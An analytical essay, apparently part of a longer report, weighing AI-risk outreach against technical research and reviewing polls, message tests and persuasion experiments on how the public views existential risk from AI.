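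Nobody knows the real total, and counting researcher-years may be the wrong way to think about it. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy argued that philosophical work could still bring fast and unexpected progress, since the few people who had tried shared many of the same assumptions. The commenter suspected that MIRI was treating the failure of its own approach as evidence against every approach. This seems to me the best objection to Bourgon's second step, although it is hard for an organisation to budget for unexpected progress.

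A delay also achieves little unless somebody uses the time. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should find ways to make humans more intelligent and then leave alignment to those smarter humans. This view is unusual, and someone who doesn't share it has a reason to keep alignment researchers employed while campaigning for a halt.

Advocates of outreach argue that politicians pass the laws that voters demand. Members of Congress have told MIRI that its book influenced their thinking. Yet when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a forum on the existential threat from AI in April 2026, he said there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. Public concern doesn't decide what a law contains, and experts can influence the details without a public campaign. In 2024 MIRI's governance researchers sent comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST and on four senators' proposals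 for AI. Outreach probably matters most for getting governments to act, and research for making those actions effective.

Finally, outreach brings in researchers. The fan fiction brought some to MIRI, and several people in the field credit Robert Miles's videos with drawing them in. Muehlhauser replies that a direct appeal attracts the wrong audience. When Yudkowsky wrote about superintelligence in MIRI's early years, the people who responded were interested in future technology but often couldn't follow the argument. His writing on how to reason attracted people who were more likely to do something useful. Warnings about powerful AI have also attracted people who went on to build it.

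### Why nobody can compare them in one unit

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, built a model to compare programmes that train researchers. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year: one year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant, the model calculates

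*researcher type × ability × the sum over a career of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)*

It then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme. In the center's simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, who would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years, so the expected output is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student. The group's total is 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per million dollars.

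The results for real and hypothetical programmes differ enormously.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One year of a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Five years of a PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
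| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The center counted one year of a scientist's work as 84 years because it assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant. Those factors multiply to 100, which discounting reduced to 84. The score for stipends fell from 18,000 per million dollars at one stage of the calculation to 340 at the end. The center called its assumptions first-pass guesses, and the table is too sensitive to them to be strong evidence.

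Abramovitch's measure for videos, quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar, relies on similar guesswork. It also counts every minute watched, including those of viewers who already agreed, whereas the research model subtracts what would have happened anyway. No one has measured how many research years a viewer minute produces.

By the center's figures, a donor who spends $1 million on a talented scientist's time buys 170 research years. The same amount spent on videos, at 200 minutes of viewing per dollar, buys 200 million minutes, or ten minutes each for 20 million viewers. Assume that a viewer who becomes a safety researcher because of the video adds 10 research years over a career.

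- If one viewer in a million does so, the videos produce 20 researchers and 200 research years, slightly more than the scientist.
- If one viewer in ten million does so, they produce 2 researchers and 20 research years, about an eighth as much as the scientist.

Outreach and technical research break even at about one new researcher for every 1.2 million viewers. An error in the number of minutes per dollar would also matter, but creators can check that against their records, which don't show how many viewers changed career because of a video. Nobody knows how many researchers Miles's videos have brought in, or how many of them would have found the field anyway. Training programmes and employers could narrow this down by asking every new researcher what first brought them in, as Muehlhauser did.

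Better records of recruitment wouldn't settle the matter for MIRI, which mainly wants its outreach to lead to a halt. To count progress towards a halt, the donor would have to decide how many research years are worth as much as, say, a one-point rise in the chance of a treaty. Someone who agrees with Bourgon that research will be too late would give up many research years for that rise, while someone who thinks a halt is impossible, or that superintelligence is many decades away, would give up very few. The answer therefore depends on the same disagreement about timing and politics that the common unit was meant to help people avoid.

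### When a writer adds more than another researcher

A good writer is most valuable where research exists but the people who need it can't use it. In 2013, the most common complaint Muehlhauser heard from top researchers was that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. A paper on the Löbian obstacle had taken about two months of researchers' time. MIRI then tried dividing the work. Yudkowsky posted rough notes on a problem to a Facebook group, and Rob Bensinger and others turned them into clear articles.

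Whether hiring a writer is better than hiring another researcher depends on whose time the writer saves. Suppose a researcher spends six months a year writing papers, and a writer could take over four months of that work. A new researcher would add twelve months, so on time alone the writer is the better choice only if the existing researcher is more than three times as productive as the new one. That is plausible in a field where hardly anyone can do the work, as MIRI saw Friendly AI in 2013, but much less plausible where there are plenty of able applicants. This calculation leaves out what outsiders gain from a paper they can understand, and it holds only if the writer knows enough mathematics not to introduce mistakes.

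MIRI's later hiring followed the same logic. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast of interviews with safety researchers, joined as a technical writer to make the governance team's research understandable to key audiences, according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). At the end of 2025, MIRI wanted writers who could explain dense technical ideas to policymakers, while its communications team planned to produce less new material and help others use what it already had. So a writer who can explain chip verification to a congressional aide would probably be more useful than one who writes another introduction to AI risk.

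Career guidance from 2025 and 2026 treats communication as a trainable skill, like research. *Newsletter 20*, a late-2025 bulletin of AI safety opportunities, recommends both the Tarbell Fellowship, a one-year programme for journalists, and a ten-week research fellowship. In October 2025, the training organisation BlueDot Impact helped run a one-day content sprint for people who knew the field and creators who were new to it. Respondents to a survey connected with an AI safety summit thought that advocacy, policy and governance deserved significantly more investment. But advocacy needs organisers and lobbyists as well as writers, and people who already work in a field aren't neutral judges of what it lacks.

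For one person, how good they would be at each job probably matters more than what the field needs on average. The research-year model weights each year of a researcher's work by their ability, so someone half as able as the average scientist counts for half as much. An excellent writer who would be only that good at research should probably write. People can also switch later. Harlan Stewart taught mathematics and programming and did research at AI Impacts before he joined MIRI's communications team, and his technical background presumably helps him decide which parts of a paper a newsletter can leave out.

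## What does the public believe, and which messages make the issue matter to it?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but hardly any mention it when asked to name the country's most important problem. People can believe a risk is real without treating it as a priority, so a campaign that changes only beliefs may not get politicians to act.

### What people tell pollsters

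Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. The poll ran from 13 to 15 September 2026, starting the day after Amodei published his essay. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% chose the highest level of risk, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) rounds this up to two thirds and adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

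The 17% are hard to interpret because the two articles describe them differently. Blaze Media reports that they believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", while Landymore reports that they are almost certain it *could*. Someone sure that AI could kill everyone may still put the chance at one in a hundred. One respondent might also use "moderate" to mean 5% and another 40%, so nobody can convert these answers into a p(doom).

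Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to choose the highest level, but 26% of Harris voters called the risk significant, compared with 17% of Trump voters.

Other pollsters have asked about similar fears in different words. YouGov asked in 2023 and again in late 2024, when MarketingProfs covered the results. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* describes an early 2026 survey of registered voters, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September.

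| Date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Late 2024 | The same | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Feb–March 2026 | AI eventually taking control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |
| September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

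Only the first two rows of the table share a question, and concern fell by ten points between them, so the table doesn't show a steady rise. A later YouGov report found that concern rose again during 2025. Quinnipiac's question is also easier to agree with than YouGov's, because something can threaten human survival without ending it. Even so, 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were *very* concerned, twice the share in YouGov's 2023 poll, and the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

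Poll results can depend as much on the answers offered as on the question. In 2025 the polling company Gallup asked Americans to choose between two descriptions of AI (BetaNews, *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't*, 2025). One called it "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use, and the other called it very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society. Each got 49%. This question let people choose a reassuring description of AI, which a question about levels of concern does not.

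Polls on slowing AI down showed a similar pattern. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over carrying on would probably be satisfied with a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

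Respondents can also hold views that seem to conflict. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Android Central reported that most of them thought AI would destroy humanity one day. But 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". Since more than half held the first view and 61% held the second, more than one in ten must have held both.

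These two beliefs can be consistent, because an AI that never outsmarts anybody could still help a government or a terrorist group kill people. Many Americans seem to have that in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. But some respondents may also call each statement likely as it comes up, because each sounds plausible and they have never had to reconcile the two.

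The Quinnipiac figures are awkward for campaigners who want to talk about misalignment. Someone who fears AI because of what bad people will do with it may want their own country to have the best AI first. That person counts towards the 73% who are concerned about human survival but may oppose the international halt that MIRI wants.

There is less data on public opinion outside the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants the public to press for AI regulation. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Across this and other polls, a steady 60% or so were concerned about losing control of AI. The paper also cites research in which both experts and the public considered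 catastrophe unlikely, so people who report concern don't necessarily expect one.

### What agreement with a sentence means

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the statement, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

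Agreeing with the statement means accepting that there is some risk of extinction and that reducing it deserves a high priority. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could agree, and so could someone who is sure it will happen. The statement mentions no costs or policies, so agreement doesn't show whether supporters would accept slower economic growth or which laws they want.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers and grouped the reasons given by the 31.2% who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

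| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Fewer than a quarter of the people who disagreed with the statement, about 7% of the whole sample, wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction. Many objected instead to the comparison with nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. The word "alongside" could mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list, and respondents who read it the first way had more to object to. Some who rejected the statement still wanted AI to be monitored carefully. The comparison made the statement memorable but may also have reduced support for it.

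Respondents who thought AI was not a threat *yet* often treated this as a complete argument. One remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another couldn't get Siri to take down a text message. These answers are from 2023, and few people would now judge AI by Siri. After July 2026, it is also harder to claim, as one respondent did, that companies "clearly can control exactly what it does". But the most common reason, that other problems matter more, is about salience and doesn't depend on what AI can do.

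### How much AI matters to voters

Before the 2026 midterm elections, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters how important 16 issues were to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, one point behind gun policy and three points ahead of environment and climate policy. The economy ranked first, with 84%.

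The issue does much worse when people aren't given a list to choose from. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks what Americans say when asked to name the country's biggest problem. From April to September 2026, the category for advances in computers and technology never rose above 1%.

On the other hand, AI seems pressing when a pollster asks only about AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 77% of voters in May called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The three results are compatible. Voters who have just been thinking about AI consider it urgent, fewer than half give it great weight beside their other concerns, and almost nobody thinks of it first. Of the three figures, the 77% is the least relevant to a senator's re-election, so a campaigner who quotes it to a senator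 is using the weakest one for that purpose.

Even Pew's 44% probably overstates how much catastrophe matters to voters, since AI also affects their jobs, schools and electricity bills. In a separate question, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres near them, and 8% liked them. Data centres could make AI a major election issue even if few voters think about superintelligence.

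Democrats and Republicans also differ more over how much AI matters to them than over how risky they think it is. Of those who supported Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans. In the Politico poll, Harris and Trump voters were much closer in how they judged the risk.

Public opinion showed some signs of change in 2026, mostly in how strongly people dislike AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share who felt angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Seismic's respondents in June 2025 ranked AI below climate change and other problems, whereas Pew's voters ranked it slightly above climate change.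 That comparison is weak because the samples and questions differed and four of Seismic's five countries were in Europe. Gallup's open question, the hardest for an issue to score well on, shows no change.

Advocates mostly agree. 80,000 Hours writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that "it isn't yet extremely important to them". It expects future incidents to suddenly change this.

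Trippenbach and colleagues argue that salience matters so much to campaigners because elites and institutions decide what happens when the public pays little attention to an issue, and that in Washington this favours the technology companies.

### Testing eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out what might make AI matter more to people. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

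The survey used maximum difference scaling, which avoids a common problem with rating scales, on which many respondents give everything high marks. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and each message was shown roughly 3,500 times. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

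Jobs ranked first among the six themes and children second. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while people more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", but it was only worst or second worst for most groups, and it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

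Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if people find all of them persuasive. The ranking would also be the same whether the best message got one person in ten to write to Congress or one in ten thousand. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, but they measured which ones people found compelling, and the two can differ. In their focus groups, for example, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

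Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore", did badly enough to pull the mental-health average down from about zero. Different messages about extinction might have done better, though probably not well enough to beat the ones about jobs.

Advocates ran the test, and they had already argued for moving away from messages about extinction. But they also think the existential risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail.

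### Why might extinction do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. They didn't test any of them in the experiment, so the evidence comes from other subjects.

They argue from terror management theory that people protect themselves from reminders of death by holding on to their existing view of the world and dismissing the message. This fits the low score for extinction, but not the rest of the results. Weapons of mass destruction also involve death, yet they scored higher than inequality. The paper itself describes intense public interest in news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, so death doesn't seem to put people off when they can picture who dies.

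Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of machines improving themselves ever faster feels unrealistic. This could help explain why so many of Rethink Priorities' respondents answered "not yet". It is less useful for explaining a ranking of short messages, which needn't mention growth, or why 63% of the public already see at least a moderate risk.

The self-reference effect explains this best. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and most people have a job or a child in the family, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that the paper credits with affecting opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI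 should become more persuasive once people can point to a real event.

### An incident in place of a warning

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was such an event, and the research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen.

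The first-round script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

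Participants in the second round also began to mention *2001*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Communicators have long tried to avoid these comparisons, but the new script included an admission that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. Engagious thinks this gave people a familiar reference point.

The result is suggestive, but the attack wasn't the only change between the rounds. The second script also acknowledged science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor. Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side. Participants found it weak, but a better-written one might have been more effective.

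Conservatives were also more open to the idea than the first round suggests. In the Fox News survey, months before the attack, 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. Perhaps conservatives in the first round objected to the messengers. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet only 26% in the Politico poll thought those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, so many people must distrust the executives but think their warnings are sincere.

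Engagious's and Seismic's findings agree more than they seem to. Engagious's successful script began with jobs, children, privacy and data centres, moved on to Hugging Face, and only then reached catastrophe and the laws that might prevent it. Seismic's respondents, by contrast, saw a sentence about extinction with nothing before it.

### What people actually sign

Both studies recorded only what people say. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) went further by running an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. It randomly assigned respondents to read nothing or one of three statements by an imaginary politician about automation, AI and the economy. None of the statements mentioned extinction. The optimistic one promised new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and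 worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. Among those who had read nothing, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table gives the change from those figures in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
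|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement most resembles a campaign message, and it used the theme that did best in Seismic's test. It made people more likely to want government action but no more willing to sign anything. In a smaller follow-up about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

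At the end of the survey, respondents could sign a petition on Change.org. Almost 43% of the full sample had said they would, and about 3% did. Of the real signatures, 52% went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one. Among people who had read no statement, slightly more had said they would sign the pessimistic petition than the balanced one, so a campaign that relied on stated intentions could have chosen the wrong petition.

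The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statement each person had read, so the table shows effects on willingness to sign, not on signing. Some people may also have failed to sign because the link didn't come right after the question. Even so, the drop from 43% willing to sign to 3% signing is a good reason to distrust any message test that ends by asking people what they would do. Battiston and colleagues estimate that 3% would amount to 6.8 million signatures across the American population. That seems far too optimistic, because a real campaign can't survey every adult on the subject and then show them a petition.

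### Is it wrong to choose the message that works?

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organisations surveying the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". His example is a large study by a British group, which found that warnings of extinction had largely failed and that messages about warfare, the environment, job losses and harm to children worked better. Ng writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them.

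Ng accepts that each of these concerns deserves serious attention, but he objects that a group looking for a useful message has no reason to present the subject fairly. He thinks the public already has a much worse view of data centres' environmental effects than the facts support, and that companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. He compares this with nuclear power where, in his account, oil companies spread exaggerated fears and the resulting delays led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. When a group argues against AI, he considers whether its position is consistent or it promotes whatever will sway people at the moment.

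Campaigners can reply that everyone who speaks in public chooses what to emphasise. Someone who worries about both extinction and unemployment isn't lying when they talk to a lorry driver about self-driving lorries. Testing can also make a message clearer without making it less true, and companies test their advertisements too. This is a good defence of campaigners who believe each of their messages and would drop one if the evidence turned against it, but not of a group that campaigns on data centres' water use while privately considering it trivial.

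Borrowed concerns also create a practical problem, more for advocates than for Ng. Voters who mobilise to protect children from chatbots will want a law that does so. Such a law could pass and satisfy them without affecting how companies train their most powerful systems. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday worries will create demand for "structural measures", but their test doesn't show that people who respond to messages about those worries will support such measures.

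In Engagious's first round, participants supported six specific policies, including safety testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want those policies could therefore ask for them without arguing that AI might cause a catastrophe. But a worldwide halt would be hard to justify to anyone who thinks the main danger is losing a job. 80,000 Hours advises people who contact their representatives about extinction or permanent loss of control to name that fear directly, so that politicians don't confuse them with people who have other complaints about AI.

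## Do arguments for AI risk change people's minds?

People can find an argument compelling without changing their beliefs. To find out whether an argument changes minds, researchers have to ask people for their views before and after they read it, or compare people who read it with similar people who didn't. Since 2023, several groups have tested arguments about AI risk this way, and most found that people were somewhat more worried afterward. The increase was often small, and very few groups checked whether it lasted beyond the day.

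### What one short text does to p(doom)

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Katja Grace, 2024) describes four informal polls in which AI Impacts tried its list of arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered", read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again. One of the texts, a control, was introduced in the same way as the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

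In the main poll, 20% of people raised their p(doom) after reading the arguments, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 points. In an earlier version, the arguments seemed to backfire. That version listed counterarguments under each argument, which the main poll did not, and of the people who saw them, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it.

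That is weak evidence of any rise. If the main poll had exactly 500 people, about 100 went up and 75 went down. If all 175 had moved at random, a split at least that uneven would occur roughly 7% of the time. The evidence that counterarguments matter is also limited, because it comes from about 40 people in a separate round who were not randomly assigned to see the counterarguments or not.

The answers also depended on the form. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers far more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Button users changed about as often as people who typed. This surprised AI Impacts, because one button could cover 5% to 25%, so switching buttons should take a larger change of mind. Button users also started with much lower probabilities, perhaps because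 options such as "<1%" made a low answer feel acceptable. Across all formats, the average starting p(doom) was 24% and the median was 11%. The layout of the form can affect answers more than the argument does, so a 1.3-point rise doesn't mean much.

The music text ranked third from last at raising p(doom) but third from the top for being compelling. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise, though people may have judged it a good argument about music. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about message tests that rely on what people call compelling. One participant, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to zero.

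The text about expert opinion did worst at raising p(doom), although advocates use that argument constantly. A commenter noticed that it gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Someone who has just said 24% and then learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate, so the text may have persuaded people in the opposite direction from the one its writers expected. Arguments about human activity getting out of control, for example through catastrophic tools or sheer speed, did best, ahead of those about AI as a rival species. With only about 45 readers per text, the order could easily be different in another sample.

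An earlier study, Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023), found a much larger rise. It had 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50, each see a news article or video, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

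A larger effect is plausible because these people had watched or read real journalism, whereas AI Impacts used a bare list of premises. But everyone in the study saw a warning, so there was no comparison group. The group's other measure was the share of people whose awareness increased, and it counted anyone whose estimate fell as "no effect". By that rule, AI Impacts' main poll would have raised awareness in 20% of people, and the 15% who became less worried would have been counted as "no effect".

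### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and had collected counterarguments beforehand, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares people's answers to an anonymous survey before and after the event.

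The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Nearly everyone already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

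| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' answers shifted most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. The self-described experts' answers didn't rise, and Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments. But only two of the ten experts changed their answer, which is too little evidence for that explanation. A better-supported conclusion is that people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. This is consistent with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where AI experts who read texts on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change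 was too small to be sure that the reading had any effect.

Even the pattern among newcomers may be misleading. The survey asked people only after the event how much they had heard before that day. People who found the talk startling might have underestimated how much they had known, and people who found it familiar might have overestimated it. This would make low familiarity appear linked to large changes in opinion even if the two were unrelated.

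The study can't show that the arguments caused the rise, mainly because it had no control group. Surveying a similar audience at a talk on another subject would have shown how much people's answers shift just from being asked twice. Some people may also have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. And people chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% would be recorded as moving from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of the two ranges.

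Missing answers are another problem. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second. Forty people answered only the first. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average among those who answered it would be too high.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their average answer before the talk was already above 50%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. So a rise among this audience is weak evidence of how the talk would affect a random group of voters, or people who already think the idea is silly. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The paper reports most of its limitations, but someone with less at stake should repeat the study.

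Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so it's unlikely that something outside the hall changed people's answers. The evening probably made some of them more worried, or at least more willing to say so. But the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of the speaker, the atmosphere and being asked the same question again.

Kestin and Soares also report that confidence rose, most of all among newcomers, who gained an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. They take this as evidence that people really updated their beliefs. But one persuasive evening could equally have made newcomers more confident than they should be about a question that has divided specialists for decades.

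### With a control group

A larger experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, avoided most of these problems by assigning people to groups at random. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans. Some read only a short definition of AI. Others also read a mock news article of a little over 400 words, either on AI's benefits ("Better Lives for Us All") or on its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education, so the experiment tested arguments about everyday concerns more than arguments about extinction.

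The article on risks lowered people's view of AI's future effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the control group, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. When people weighed AI's benefits against its risks, the article on risks moved their answers 0.67 towards risk, and the article on benefits moved them 0.24 towards benefit. The article on risks also made people slightly more supportive of federal regulation (by 0.21 points) and more inclined to agree that scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI applications. But it lowered their faith in science's ability to solve problems, which an advocate of AI safety research presumably wouldn't want.

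The bad news therefore changed people's views about twice as much as the good news, or more. But each article combined several arguments, so nobody can tell which one changed people's views. A 2021 experiment used a single sentence, and its negative version warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among people who read nothing. The article may have had a larger effect because it was longer, or because it also dealt with things people encounter in ordinary life.

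The comparison with the control group is also imperfect, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The final groups were 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. Unless the researchers planned unequal groups, the rule removed a large share of the readers, and the patient ones who remained may have been easier to persuade than the average person in the control group.

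### Fear, victims and human verbs

The tone of a warning might affect how far it moves people. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger described an experiment with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. It is closer to the subject than the *Science Communication* experiment because all three of her articles explained how powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article dealt only with the dangers, one emphasised promising work on reducing them, and one moved from fear to hope. There was also a control group.

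The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% chose the highest of seven levels of existential risk, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing the lowest level was a third of the control group's. It also increased support for a pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for regulating AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. An automatic summary posted under the results nevertheless concluded that hope works better for regulation.

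Roniger used people's reported emotions to try to explain why the articles had these effects. Fear seemed to raise readers' sense of risk, while the frightening article's lower credibility reduced it. The hopeful article seemed to gain support for regulation because readers found it more credible and became more confident that regulation would work. This is a sensible account, but she randomized only which article people read, so the emotions may not have caused the effects. Someone who already worried about AI, for example, may have both felt more fear and rated the risk higher. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could be responsible. She wrote that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asked readers to treat the results with caution.

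Another student project, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, compared stories with statistics. Its 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Every story increased concern, and versions about one named or identifiable victim increased it more than versions with figures for the scale of the problem. This may help explain why messages about jobs and children ranked above those about extinction in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, since human extinction has no individual victims yet. But the most compelling story, about someone harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in the future, so describing a victim can apparently make even an event that hasn't happened vivid.

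A reader of that post objected that concern is a good measure only when people have understood something true. The objection applies to most of these studies, because an inaccurate story could score highest in them.

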